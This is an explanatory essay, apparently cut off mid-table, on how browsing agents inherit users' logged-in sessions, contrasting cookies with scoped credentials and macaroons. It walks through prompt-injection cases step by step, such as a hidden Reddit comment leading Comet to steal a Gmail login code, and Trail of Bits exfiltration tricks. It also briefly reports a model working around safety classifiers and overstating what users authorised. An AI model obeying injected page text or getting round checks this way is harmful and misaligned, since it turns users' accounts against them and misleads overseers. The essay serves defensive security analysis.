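# Browsing agents and logged-in accounts: inherited cookies versus scoped, delegated credentials

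## How websites recognise a user, and what a browsing agent inherits

A browsing agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task by reading and operating the same web pages a person would use. It can compare prices, fill in forms, book travel or sort an inbox. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one, and Browser Use, an open-source project, lets developers build their own. Many of the tasks people want done require logging in to a mailbox, a bank account or an employer's expense system. The agent therefore needs authority, meaning a way to get a website to accept its actions. It can use the browser in which the user is already logged in, which lets it do nearly everything the user can, or it can hold a credential that permits only some of those actions. How these two options differ depends on what a website checks when it receives a request, which for most sites is a cookie.

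### What happens at login

HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages, treats each request independently, so a site needs some other way to connect a login with the requests that follow it. One way is a cookie, a small piece of data that a server sends to a browser and that the browser sends back with later requests. MDN's *Using HTTP cookies*, a reference page for web developers, describes a basic sign-in. The user submits her credentials, and the server checks them and replies with a cookie containing a session ID. When she moves to another page on the site, the browser sends the cookie with the request. The server looks up the ID and, if it is still valid, returns the page meant for her.

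*Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), a revision of the internet standard for the mechanism, gives an example in which the server sends `Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42` and the browser includes `Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42` in later requests. Those requests don't need the password. The server treats whoever presents the SID string as the user, so a thief who copies it into another browser gets the account. A cookie used this way is called a session cookie, although browser documentation also uses the term for any cookie that the browser deletes when it closes. Bingler and colleagues suggest two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a typical session identifier, so a login can easily outlast the task that prompted it.

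A server can set which hosts and paths receive a cookie, when it expires and whether it may travel over an unencrypted connection. These settings don't limit what the user can do on the site, so the cookie that lets her read her bank balance will usually let her move money too. A site can add its own limits. Bingler and colleagues describe a design with one cookie for reading and another for writing, in which the site asks for a fresh login if the write cookie is missing. Many banks likewise ask for a code before a payment to a new payee. Each site decides whether to add such checks, and neither the user nor her agent can add them from outside.

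The browser also attaches the cookie whether the request comes from a click by the user, a script on the page or a form on another site. In cross-site request forgery, an attack much older than AI agents, a hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site with the visitor's cookies attached. Bingler and colleagues trace the problem to ambient authority, which is authority that a request picks up from its surroundings. Browsers now hold back many cookies when a request starts on a different site. This does not stop an agent working in a tab that is open at the bank, because its requests start on the bank's own pages. The cookie contains no information about who or what is operating the browser, though the site may find other hints, such as the rhythm of the clicks.

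### The agent's loop

A language model only produces text, so a browsing agent needs a second program to turn that text into actions. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes a cycle in which the program sends the task to the model, and the model returns one or more actions, such as clicking at a certain position, scrolling or typing. The program runs them in the browser and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model stops returning actions. Many agents read the page's underlying structure alongside the screenshot or instead of it. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) found this to be the more common method. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends that the model write short scripts to drive the browser, so that one turn of the cycle can cover several clicks.

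In every version, the model chooses the action and the browser makes the request. Suppose the model returns a click on a button marked "Pay". The program passes the click to the browser, the page submits its form to the bank, and the browser adds the session cookie, just as it would for the user's own click. The cookie is not in the model's input and does not need to be.

For the same reason, hiding secrets from the model gives only limited protection. Mudryi and colleagues describe how Browser Use lets a user store passwords under placeholder names. The model writes the placeholder, and the program swaps in the real value just before typing it. This improves privacy because the company that runs the model never receives the password. Once the login succeeds, though, the agent can use the whole session.

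What an agent inherits depends on which browser it controls, and Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) sort agents on this basis in *Mind the Web*. An extension in the user's everyday browser has access to her tabs and active sessions. An agent that launches a clean browser on her machine begins logged out, although it can still reach her local files. An agent in a remote sandbox starts without her logins or local files, but some remote agents let her log in there and save the login for later sessions.

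One company can offer both arrangements. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, describes an extension that clicks, types and fills in forms "using your existing logins". 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has a built-in browser with an isolated profile. An inherited session is one that the user opened and that the agent can use without any further grant. The argument for inheriting sessions is mostly that the agent can use more sites. Anthropic explains that many services connect directly to Claude, but internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals often do not. An agent in a logged-in browser can use those without any work by the people who run them.

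### Prompt injection and the same-origin policy

Prompt injection is text that an AI system finds in the content it reads and treats as instructions. It works because the model receives both the web page and the user's request as input and has to judge which sentences to obey. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer. Shapira and colleagues assume only that the attacker can place content where the agent will read it, such as a product review or an advertisement, and they word the instructions as helpful advice about the task. Developers have since cut the success rate sharply. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 scenarios with the company's extra safeguards switched on, and 3.7% of the time without them. The following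 month, Anthropic still wrote that its measures "cannot eliminate" the risk. An agent can also exceed its instructions without an attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 records cases, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. With or without an attacker, the damage an agent can do is limited by the authority it holds.

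Browsers keep sites apart with a strong rule called the same-origin policy. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a page, so `https://bank.com` and `https://attacker.com` are different origins. A page from one origin cannot read or change the pages and stored data of another, so a hostile site in one tab cannot read the bank's page in the next. A browsing agent that reads both pages can carry text between them. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examined seven browser agents early that year. On ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, the researchers got the agent to summarise a page, pick up content from an embedded frame of another origin and enter it into a form that went to the attacker. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for the same theft if an injection succeeded. OpenAI declined the researchers'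 report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. That objection concerns how easily an attacker can deceive the agent, and does not affect the finding that a deceived agent can cross a boundary that a web page cannot.

### The invoice task

Suppose a user is logged in to a dozen sites, including her email and her bank. She asks an agent to find a plumber's invoice in her email and pay it if it is for at most $180. The agent only needs permission to read one message and make one payment to one payee within that limit. But the task is awkward to do safely, because anyone who knows her address can email her, so the agent has to read text written by strangers. The $180 limit also appears only in her instruction to the agent, which the bank never receives.

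The main alternative to a cookie is an access token, a credential that a service issues to let a program act for a user without her password or cookies. The token comes with scopes, which are named sets of permitted actions. A mail service might issue a token that lets a program read messages but not send them. The user approves the scopes on a consent screen, usually through a protocol called OAuth, and the service refuses any request outside them.

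Between the borrowed browser and the token lie several other arrangements.

| Arrangement | How the agent gets in | Whom the site sees | What can refuse a step outside the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited session | The user's open logins | The user | The agent's own checks, or rules the site applies to every customer |
| Separate empty profile | No logins until someone adds one | A stranger, then whoever logs in | The missing login |
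| Account of the agent's own | A login in the agent's name | The agent | The permissions on that account |
| Live session with limits | The user's logins, behind a filter | The user | The software that runs the filter |
| Scoped token | A token the service issues | The agent, acting for the user | The service |

With an inherited session, the agent can immediately search the user's mail, open the invoice, switch to the bank and pay. It could also read the rest of her correspondence, write to her contacts in her name, pay a different person a larger sum, or act on the ten other sites where she is logged in. Access to her mailbox could let it into still more accounts, since many services reset a forgotten password by emailing a link. Only the agent's own behaviour and any checks its developer has added keep it to the errand. Claude in Chrome, for instance, asks the user before a purchase, and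 a separate check compares other consequential actions with her original request. The site takes no part in those checks and treats the agent's actions as the user's own. Security engineers call this impersonation, as distinct from delegation, in which the grant names the agent as a separate party.

A browser profile is a separate store of cookies, history and settings, so an agent in an empty profile is not logged in to any account. It cannot begin the invoice task until the user signs in to her mail and her bank inside that profile. It then has two complete sessions instead of the twelve it might have had. The other ten accounts are out of its immediate reach, but it has the same powers within the mailbox and the bank as before.

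Giving the agent its own accounts limits what can be misused. The user might forward the invoice to the agent's email address and put $180 in its payment account. The agent's mailbox then holds only one of her messages, and it cannot spend more than the balance. The drawback is that she has to find the invoice herself, which was half of what she wanted done, or write a forwarding rule that catches it.

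A live session with limits keeps the user's logins but puts a software filter between the agent and the sites. The filter might allow only the mail and bank origins, or might let the agent read messages but block the request that sends one. OpenAI's example for developers uses a fictional parcel-pickup page, where the agent may only take screenshots and left-click a single control. Such a rule is easy to write for a page the developer knows in advance, but much harder for an unfamiliar site, where somebody has to work out which button or request moves the money.

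With scoped tokens, the mail service could grant read-only access, and a payment service could issue a credential good for one payment of up to $180. The payment service would then enforce her spending limit, whatever the agent had read or concluded. Both services would have to offer such grants, and she could choose only among the scopes they had defined. A token also wouldn't make the agent better at judging invoices. A credential limited only by amount would allow the agent to pay a forged $175 bill into a fraudster's account, but one that also named the plumber as payee would block the payment.

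## The capability argument against ambient authority

An inherited session gives an agent far more authority than it needs to pay one invoice. The agent also never has to choose which authority it is using, which would be a weakness even if the user were logged in only to her mail and her bank. Security researchers call this kind of authority ambient, and they were arguing against it before the web existed.

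### Exercised but not selected

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The "user" in this definition is usually a program. It has ambient authority if it can get something done merely by naming an object and an action, because the permission comes from its surroundings and not from the request. In the paper's example, a Unix program asks the operating system to let it read a file, which it identifies by name. The operating system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program is running under. The program never presents a credential for that particular file. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, in which each door opens for the right people.

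A request to a website works the same way. The URL and form fields specify the object and the action, such as a payment to a certain account, and the browser adds the session cookie. Whoever filled in the form did not choose the cookie or say what it was for.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident that this arrangement caused about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler that was stored in a directory called SYSX and recorded statistics about its use in a file there, (SYSX)STAT. To let it record them, Tymshare's staff had given the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX. Customers could also tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output, and one customer supplied the name (SYSX)BILL, the file that held the company's billing records. The compiler passed the name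 to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The customer supplied the name of the file, but the authority to write to it came from Tymshare, and nothing checked that this authority was meant to be used on a file the customer had named. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both the customer and Tymshare and could not tell the operating system which of them it was acting for.

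The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler could refuse file names in SYSX, but some people had a legitimate reason to send output there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff granted the licence. Tymshare eventually added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its own authority and its customer's. But some applications soon needed more than two sets of authority, and other things besides files needed protecting.

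Cookies follow the same pattern. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard for cookies, notes that they encourage site operators to separate designation (the URL) from authorisation (the cookie). A browser may then supply the user's authorisation for a request an attacker designated, as in cross-site request forgery. Bingler and colleagues keep the passage in their revision fifteen years later.

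With a browsing agent, the mix-up can happen inside the bank's own page. A stranger's email might contain an account number and a plausible reason to pay it. If the model copies that number into the payment form, the stranger has chosen the payee, but the payment is made with the authority of the user's cookie. In the Tymshare case, the customer similarly chose the file and Tymshare supplied the licence.

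### Joining the name to the permission

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it in specified ways. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability to the statistics file. A customer who wants debugging output hands over a capability to the output file instead of typing its name. The compiler uses the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A customer with no right to write to BILL has no capability for writing to it to hand over, so the compiler doesn't need to check file names.

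Miller, Yee and Shapiro call the central property "no designation without authority". Where it holds, a program cannot refer to an object without presenting the permission to use it. The program therefore chooses which authority to use for every request, and none of that authority is ambient.

How a user tells a program what to work on therefore affects how much authority the program needs. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro show this in *The Structure of Authority* (2005) with two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names. Since the user might name any of her files, `cp` needs access to all of them. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell, which interprets typed commands, opens the two files and passes them to `cat` already open. `cat` could do its job with access to nothing else. Unix nevertheless runs both programs with all of the user's authority.

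A browsing agent in a logged-in browser is like the Unix command `cp`, which receives file names as text and needs access to any file the user might name. The agent receives the words "the plumber's invoice" and needs access to anything those words might refer to.

Capabilities also let a user end one program's access without losing her own. Miller, Yee and Shapiro describe Alice giving Bob access to Carol through a forwarder, a small object that passes on Bob's messages. When Alice disables the forwarder, Bob's reference stops working, as does any copy he has given to someone else. With an inherited session, logging out to stop the agent generally logs the user out too.

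Capability-based operating systems keep capabilities separate from ordinary data, so a program cannot pass one on merely by sending text. Web credentials are strings of characters, so anyone who holds one can copy it and give it to someone else. Barth suggests that sites might put a secret in the URL, so that a link both names a resource and authorises anyone who has the link to use it, but adds that this is "not a panacea".

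### Attenuation with macaroons

Attenuation means making a weaker credential from a stronger one. A user needs it to give an agent less authority than she has, but a session cookie doesn't permit it because she cannot edit the string to make it read-only.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can restrict without contacting the service that issued it. A macaroon is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, but it carries a list of conditions called caveats. The service accepts a request only if it meets every caveat.

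Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Nobody can feasibly produce the right code for a new message without the key, and the code does not reveal the key. In a macaroon, the code from each step becomes the key for the next.

Suppose a payment service issues the user's software a macaroon with the identifier `n` and keeps the matching root key `K` to itself. The software starts with `s0`, which gives full access to the payment account, and adds three caveats before it hands anything to the agent:

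```
s0 = HMAC(K,  n)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "payee = the plumber's account")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= $180")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 18:00 today")
```

The agent receives `n`, the three caveats in plain text and the final code `s3`, but not `K`, `s0`, `s1` or `s2`. It sends the macaroon with each payment request. The service uses `n` to find `K`, repeats the four steps and compares its result with `s3`. If they match, it checks each caveat against the payment. A transfer of $175 to the plumber at four o'clock succeeds, while a transfer of the same amount to a different account fails on the first caveat.

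If an injected instruction leads the agent to try to remove the time limit, the attempt fails because the shortened macaroon would need the code `s2`, which the agent cannot work out from `s3`. The agent also cannot change $180 to $1,800, because that would alter `s2` and therefore `s3`, and it lacks the key to compute the new values. It can add a caveat, because `s3` serves as the key for another step. For example, it might add a $100 spending limit before passing the job to a helper agent. Adding "amount <= $5,000" would not raise the limit, because the $180 caveat still has to hold. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formalizes these properties, and Birgisson and colleagues report that it includes complete security proofs for three versions of the design.

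These three caveats would still let the agent pay the plumber $180 twice before six o'clock, because each payment satisfies all of them. To limit the agent to one payment, the service must record that it has already honoured macaroon `n`.

Narrowing a credential locally also saves time when one agent hands work to another. In *CAPMAS*, Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026) used macaroons in a system of cooperating AI agents and found delegation about 30 times faster than with a standard method in which an agent must ask a central server for each new token.

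A caveat can also require a third party's approval. For example, the user's software might require an approval service on her phone to confirm the payment. The software creates a fresh key and puts two encrypted copies in the caveat, one for the approval service and one for the payment service. Once the user confirms, the approval service uses the key to make a second macaroon, which the agent sends with the first. The payment service decrypts its own copy of the key and uses it to check the second macaroon, so it needs no direct relationship with the approval service.

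Anyone who steals a macaroon can use it for anything its caveats allow. Only the issuing service can verify it, because verification requires `K`, and anyone who has `K can write whatever caveats they like. The service must also understand the caveats. A caveat about the payee is useful only if the payment service compares payees when it checks requests. In *Macaroons*, a talk on deploying them, Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them, although existing OAuth fields such as scope and expiry time can serve as caveats.

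### The invoice task with a deceived agent

Two narrow grants might be enough for the invoice task. The mail service lets the agent read only messages from the plumber's address, and the payment service allows one payment of up to $180 to the plumber's account before six o'clock. The mail grant keeps most strangers' messages away from the agent, but an attacker could still break into the plumber's mailbox and send messages from it. In the worst case, the agent then attempts whatever the attacker wants.

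| What the attacker wants | Agent with a dozen open sessions | Agent with the two grants |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $175 into the attacker's account | Succeeds unless the bank's own checks stop it | The payment service refuses the payee |
| Find a password-reset email and open the link | Succeeds | The mail service refuses to show the message |
| Write to the user's contacts in her name | Succeeds | The agent has no permission to send mail |
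| Change something in one of the other ten accounts | Succeeds unless that site asks for a fresh login | The agent has no credential for the site |
| Pay the plumber $180 for work nobody did | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Copy the invoice to an outside website | Succeeds | Succeeds if the agent can also visit that website |

The last two rows show why the argument establishes only a limit on damage. If services enforce the grants properly, and the agent cannot forge a credential, widen one or find another, then the harm it can do with the user's authority is limited to the actions that services will accept on its credentials and everything those actions can trigger. This is true however capable the model is and however thoroughly someone has deceived it. The argument doesn't show that the agent will choose well among the permitted actions, or that the permitted actions and their consequences are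 few.

Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is direct access, from authority, which also includes what a program can bring about indirectly. An agent might have permission only to read a user's entire mailbox, but if it can also open web pages, it can follow a password-reset link in an email and take over another account. A user who considered only the agent's permissions would underestimate her exposure.

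Their example of a limit on damage is the card game Solitaire. On an ordinary computer, the game runs with all of the player's authority, so a corrupted copy could delete her files or search her email. If that copy could only draw in its own window, respond to her clicks and save to a file she picked, it could do no worse than spoil the game or misreport her score.

Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro also picture a system's exposure as a grid. Each program has a row, whose height is the chance that someone corrupts or confuses it, and each asset has a column, whose width is the damage an attacker could do with it. The exposure is the total area of the cells where a program can access an asset. Better training and safeguards, such as those in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, reduce the height of the agent's row, while narrower grants remove cells from it. Because height and width multiply, the practical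 case for narrow grants is weaker when attackers almost never fool the model. It weakens least for assets like a bank account or a main mailbox, where one successful attack can do a lot of damage and an attacker can easily keep trying.

### Three objections

A deceived agent can do harm without exceeding the authority it was granted. Miller, Yee and Shapiro concede that removing ambient authority makes confused deputies avoidable but does not guarantee that anyone will avoid them. They give the example of a person who tries every key on the ring to open a door. Software that holds twenty tokens for an agent and automatically attaches whichever one works would have the same fault, in effect turning the capabilities back into ambient authority.

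The reply is that the user can know the worst case before she starts. For the invoice, it is an unjustified $180 payment to a plumber she knows and the exposure of some messages about her pipes. This reply is weaker when the task itself needs dangerous authority. An agent that answers her email must be able to write in her name, which is what an impostor would want. Narrow grants would keep that agent out of her bank account but do little to protect her correspondence, so she would have to rely on the model's judgement or read the drafts herself.

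Users also can't know in advance what authority an open-ended task will need. Someone who asks an agent to book a weekend in Lisbon does not yet know which airline or hotel it will choose. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro make this objection to sandboxes that fix a program's permissions at launch, since the least authority a program needs changes as it runs. Letting the program ask for more as it runs can overwhelm the user with dialog boxes. They propose granting authority "just-in-time" instead of "just-in-case", when a request makes clear what the program needs. CapDesk, an experimental desktop, and Polaris, an HP Labs prototype for existing applications, showed that working software could do this.

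The Lisbon trip suits that approach fairly well. The agent can compare public prices without any account, and by the time it needs to pay, the grant can name a specific flight and price. However, someone has to be available to make the grant, so an agent working overnight would stop at the first purchase. The user could approve a travel budget beforehand, which is looser but still limits the loss. Searching private accounts is harder. If she has forgotten the plumber's name, the agent may have to read much of her mailbox to find the invoice, and waiting to make the grant until then would not narrow it.

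Somebody also has to choose each grant, and people are bad at answering permission prompts. Yee (2004) explains in *Aligning Security and Usability* that a program's prompt interrupts the user, often without giving her the context she needs to judge the request, and that frequent prompts train her to dismiss them. Yee calls this security by admonition and contrasts it with security by designation, in which the user's act of telling a program what to do also gives it the authority to do it.

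The standard example of designation is a file-choosing dialog known as a powerbox. The application starts with no access to the user's files. The operating system displays the dialog, the user picks a file, and the operating system hands the application that file already open, much as the shell does for `cat`. In the common design, the application can already open all of the user's files, and the dialog returns only the name of the one she picked. The user makes the same clicks in both designs, but with a powerbox, choosing the file also grants access to it. Yee proposes the same treatment for email, with an address book that lets a program write only to the people the user selects. *Not One Click for Security* (Karp, Stiegler and Close, 2009) describes a file-sharing tool built on this principle, in which users made all the security decisions through ordinary acts of choosing and sharing.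 For the web, capOS's design proposal *Standard App Capabilities* cites Google Drive's file picker, which can limit an application to the files a user gives it.

For the invoice, the user might select the message in her mail program and pick the plumber from her bank's list of payees. Those choices would create both grants without a separate permission prompt. The agent must not be able to operate the windows where she makes them, or it could grant itself any access they offer. She would have to find the invoice first, as she would if she were forwarding it to an agent's own mailbox. Yee makes an exception for search tools and disk utilities, which need the whole disk because nobody could pick out every file for them. An agent that has to search for something needs a similar exception for reading, but it can still be required to wait for her to choose the payee before it pays.

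Software might make some of these choices for her. In Veski and colleagues' system, a central identity service compares the user's request with descriptions of every available privilege. It writes the closest matches, up to a fixed number, into a macaroon before any agent starts work, so text that an agent reads later cannot enlarge the grant. The selection was perfect for about 90% of test requests and took less than 20 milliseconds with more than 3,100 operations to choose from. It also cut unnecessary privileges by 99.5% compared with passing on everything the user could do. An imperfect selection can omit a privilege the agent needs, so someone may still have to step in. The method also depends on a stable catalogue of operations known to the identity service in advance. A company can compile one for its internal systems, but a browsing agent also visits sites that don't offer one.

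## Perplexity's Comet: an agent that acts in every logged-in account

Comet is a web browser from Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine. It came out in July 2025 with a sidebar assistant that can read the open page, search the browsing history and operate sites much as a person would. The assistant works in the user's browser, so it inherits every session she has open. Within weeks, engineers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, had used a Reddit comment to make the assistant use those sessions against the user's interests.

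### Why the agent uses the open logins

The *Comet* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, quotes Perplexity as saying the product is for "everything that can be delegated, from wrangling inboxes to ordering groceries". Nearly all of that happens behind a login. A Comet user can ask the agent in one sentence to pay the plumber, and it can start at once. She doesn't have to approve a consent screen, sign in again or fetch a code from her phone.

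With scoped tokens, an agent can finish an errand only if every site involved issues them. If the mail service issues tokens and the bank does not, the agent can find the invoice but cannot pay it. An inherited session works on both sites, and on the website of a village sports club that will never offer tokens. It also gives the agent access to the saved delivery address, the member's price and the half-filled basket, which an agent outside the account would not see.

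A modest security argument for this arrangement is that the user does not have to give Perplexity her bank password, because Comet keeps the cookies in a browser profile on her machine. The chat and the agent's sessions run on Perplexity's servers, however, and the company's model receives text from the pages the agent reads.

### From a summary to a stolen login code

*Agentic Browser Security*, published by Chaikin and Sahib in August 2025, reports Brave's findings about Comet, which the two had examined while Brave developed its own agent. In their demonstration, an attacker commented on a Reddit post and put instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks it. When the user opened the post and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating the user's words from the page's text. The model then followed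 the instructions in the comment without any further action from the user.

| What the agent did | Inherited session it used | What would happen without that session |
|---|---|---|
| Read the post and the hidden comment | None, because the page is public | The step would still work |
| Opened Perplexity's account page and copied the user's email address | Perplexity | The agent would find a login page and no address |
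| Asked Perplexity to email a one-time login code to that address | None | The step would still work |
| Opened Gmail and read the code | Gmail | Google would ask for a login, and the agent would not get the code |
| Replied to the comment with the address and the code | Reddit | Reddit would not accept the reply |

The attacker then reads the reply and uses the address and code to log in to Perplexity as the user.

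The user's existing login was an obstacle at this step, because Perplexity had no reason to send a code to someone already logged in. To get around this, the agent went to `perplexity.ai.`, with a full stop at the end. Browsers treat that as a different domain from `perplexity.ai`, so the existing login did not apply and the agent could start a new one.

Of the three sessions the agent used, the attack required only the one at Gmail, because the code was in the victim's mailbox. The attacker could have done without her Perplexity account page by already knowing her email address or by having the agent read it in the mailbox, where it is normally displayed. The agent could also have sent the code without replying on Reddit, for example by opening a web address on the attacker's server with the code written into it. To work without the Perplexity or Reddit session, the attacker would only have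 had to write a different comment.

Chaikin and Sahib call the same-origin policy "effectively useless" here because the agent visited each page as the user. The United Nations University warns organisations considering Comet that auditors will attribute the agent's actions to the human user.

The summary needed none of these logins. Chaikin and Sahib ask why a browser should be able to open someone's email to summarise a Reddit discussion. They recommend marking page content as untrusted and checking each proposed action against the user's request, which would both make the model less likely to carry out an attack. They would also have the browser ask the user before sensitive steps. Only their remaining proposal, to isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing and keep its permissions minimal, would remove the agent's access to the mailbox. Brave had a commercial interest in criticising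 a rival, but Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability and began fixing it.

### Perplexity's repairs

Perplexity had seen this kind of attack before it released Comet, because it had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the browser. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes the April 2025 audit. In each of the five exploits the testers built, a user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the agent sent her Gmail messages to the attacker's server. In one, the article on the page was supposedly split into pieces that the agent had to fetch and combine. The link to one piece redirected to Gmail, where the user was logged in, and the agent copied her mail as if it were part of the article.

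Another version added a fake system warning that happened to contain spelling mistakes. The attack worked, but when the testers corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Behaviour like this would make it hard to predict which text the agent will obey. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit helped the company close the gaps before launch, but about three months later Brave used different wording to get data out of Gmail.

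Chaikin and Sahib reported their attack on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity had a first fix two days later. A retest the next day found it incomplete. The vulnerability appeared closed on 13 August, and Brave published its post on 20 August. Brave then updated the post to say that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack. According to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity's Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*, Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data. Brave's post records no later retest.

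Another route to the mailbox emerged that autumn. *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (Schneier, 2025) relays a finding by the security firm LayerX that a crafted link could carry hidden instructions to Comet's assistant and direct it to connected services such as email and calendar. Deliberately connecting a mailbox to an assistant can therefore expose the mailbox in much the same way as leaving a session open, if the connection covers everything in it.

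In November 2025 Perplexity gave users more control over Comet's assistant. The Hans India's *Perplexity's Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* reports that the assistant may now ask before it takes on a task, and that the user can do the task herself, let the assistant do it once or give ongoing permission. The assistant also stops for approval at high-risk steps such as logging in or buying something. After the user permits an interaction, Comet remembers the choice for the rest of the task, according to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025).

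The pause at logins might have interrupted the Reddit attack when the agent asked for a code. It might not have protected the mailbox, because reading mail in an open session is neither a login nor a purchase. An attacker who wanted the user's emails, like the one in the April audit, would not need the login step.

AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet introduces homepage privacy widget and local data controls* (2025) describes a setting that lets Comet users block the assistant on particular websites. Blocking Gmail would have stopped the theft of the code, but it would also have disabled the inbox help that Perplexity advertises. A blocklist also protects only the accounts the user thinks to add. The permissions guide for Anthropic's Chrome extension describes site-by-site approval. Even on a site the user has approved for all actions, the extension asks again before it downloads a file, enters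 potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. For everything else on that site, the agent can use the user's whole session.

It is less clear how often Comet asks for approval in practice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Comet as proceeding autonomously once started, and the index's reviewers had not seen it ask for approval. They may have tested it before the November update, or given it tasks that did not trigger a request.

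In June 2026, LayerX reported that it could get AI browsers to disclose sensitive data by presenting the request as part of a game. All six tools it tested leaked data, and most of the vendors had not yet fixed the problem, according to *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026). *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) names Comet and ChatGPT Atlas among the six. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) listed Comet with four other products whose agents a malicious browser extension could manipulate.

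That month, Perplexity also began charging usage credits for Comet's browser control, which annoyed paying subscribers, Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*. Credits may reduce how often people use the agent, but not what it can do in an account. The prompts and blocklist affect when and where it acts, but on any site where it may act, it still uses the user's own session.

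### Other agents that reuse the user's cookies

Trail of Bits later examined several other agentic browsers and published the results in January 2026 as *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. It does not name the products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. It traces the problem to the browsers' automatic reuse of the user's cookies for the agent's requests.

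In the simplest demonstration, the agent read instructions on an outside page, opened a service where the user was logged in and found the user's name in the welcome message. It then disclosed the name by opening a web address that contained it. Restricting the agent to approved domains did not reliably prevent this. The testers had it open a nonexistent subdomain of an approved site, with the stolen data as the first part of the address. The browser had to look up the address, and anyone watching unencrypted lookups could read the data.

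Trail of Bits compares this to cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page triggers a request but usually cannot read the reply. An agent reads the reply and can pass it to the attacker.

An agent that shares the user's cookie store can also log her in to an account without her asking. The testers built a page containing a login link for an account they controlled. An agent asked to summarise the page opened the link and silently logged the user in to that account. She might then enter private information there, believing the account was hers.

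Some of the damage stayed within a single site. The testers sent a user a malicious direct message on Instagram. When she asked the agent to summarize her latest message, it collected contact names or snippets of other conversations. If the agent could operate the page, it could also send that data out through Instagram's chat. Limiting the agent to Instagram would not have prevented this, since the stranger's message, the private data and the chat were all in the same account.

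The assessment shows that these attacks worked on real products. It does not give the number of products or the success rate of each attack, so it cannot show how common the weaknesses are or which browser a cautious user should choose.

For the short term, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser instance that has none of the user's cookies, history or stored data. The firm acknowledges that this removes much of the convenience that makes these products attractive, and that having to log in again adds friction. A separate tool for each service, such as one for Gmail, would also limit the agent's authority, but a vendor might need dozens of them and the agent would still struggle with uncommon sites.

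Its longer-term proposal extends the same-origin policy to the agent's conversation. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the conversation. While the list was empty, the agent could make requests freely. With one origin on the list, it could make requests only to that origin, and with more than one, it could make none. The rule would have stopped the Reddit attack, because an agent that had read the Reddit page could not have opened Gmail. It would also stop the invoice errand, because an agent that had read the plumber's email could not go on to the bank. The Instagram attack could still succeed through Instagram's own chat.

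### Seven browsers on the same test pages

Roesner and Kohlbrenner named the seven products they tested. They ran each one on small web pages about a fictional Alice and the animals she likes, with a different animal in each part of a page, so an agent's answer revealed which parts it had read. To test for the user's cookies, they made one page say that Alice liked pigs if the browser sent a certain cookie and cows if it did not. Every product could answer "pigs", so each one was either reading the page already open in the user's browser or loading it again with the user's cookies.

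The products differed much more in what else they could read and whether they could act.

| Product | Reads the page as personalised for the user | Reads embedded content from another origin | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | Yes | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | Yes | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary chat | Yes | No | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
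| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes, in its logged-in setting | Yes | Yes |
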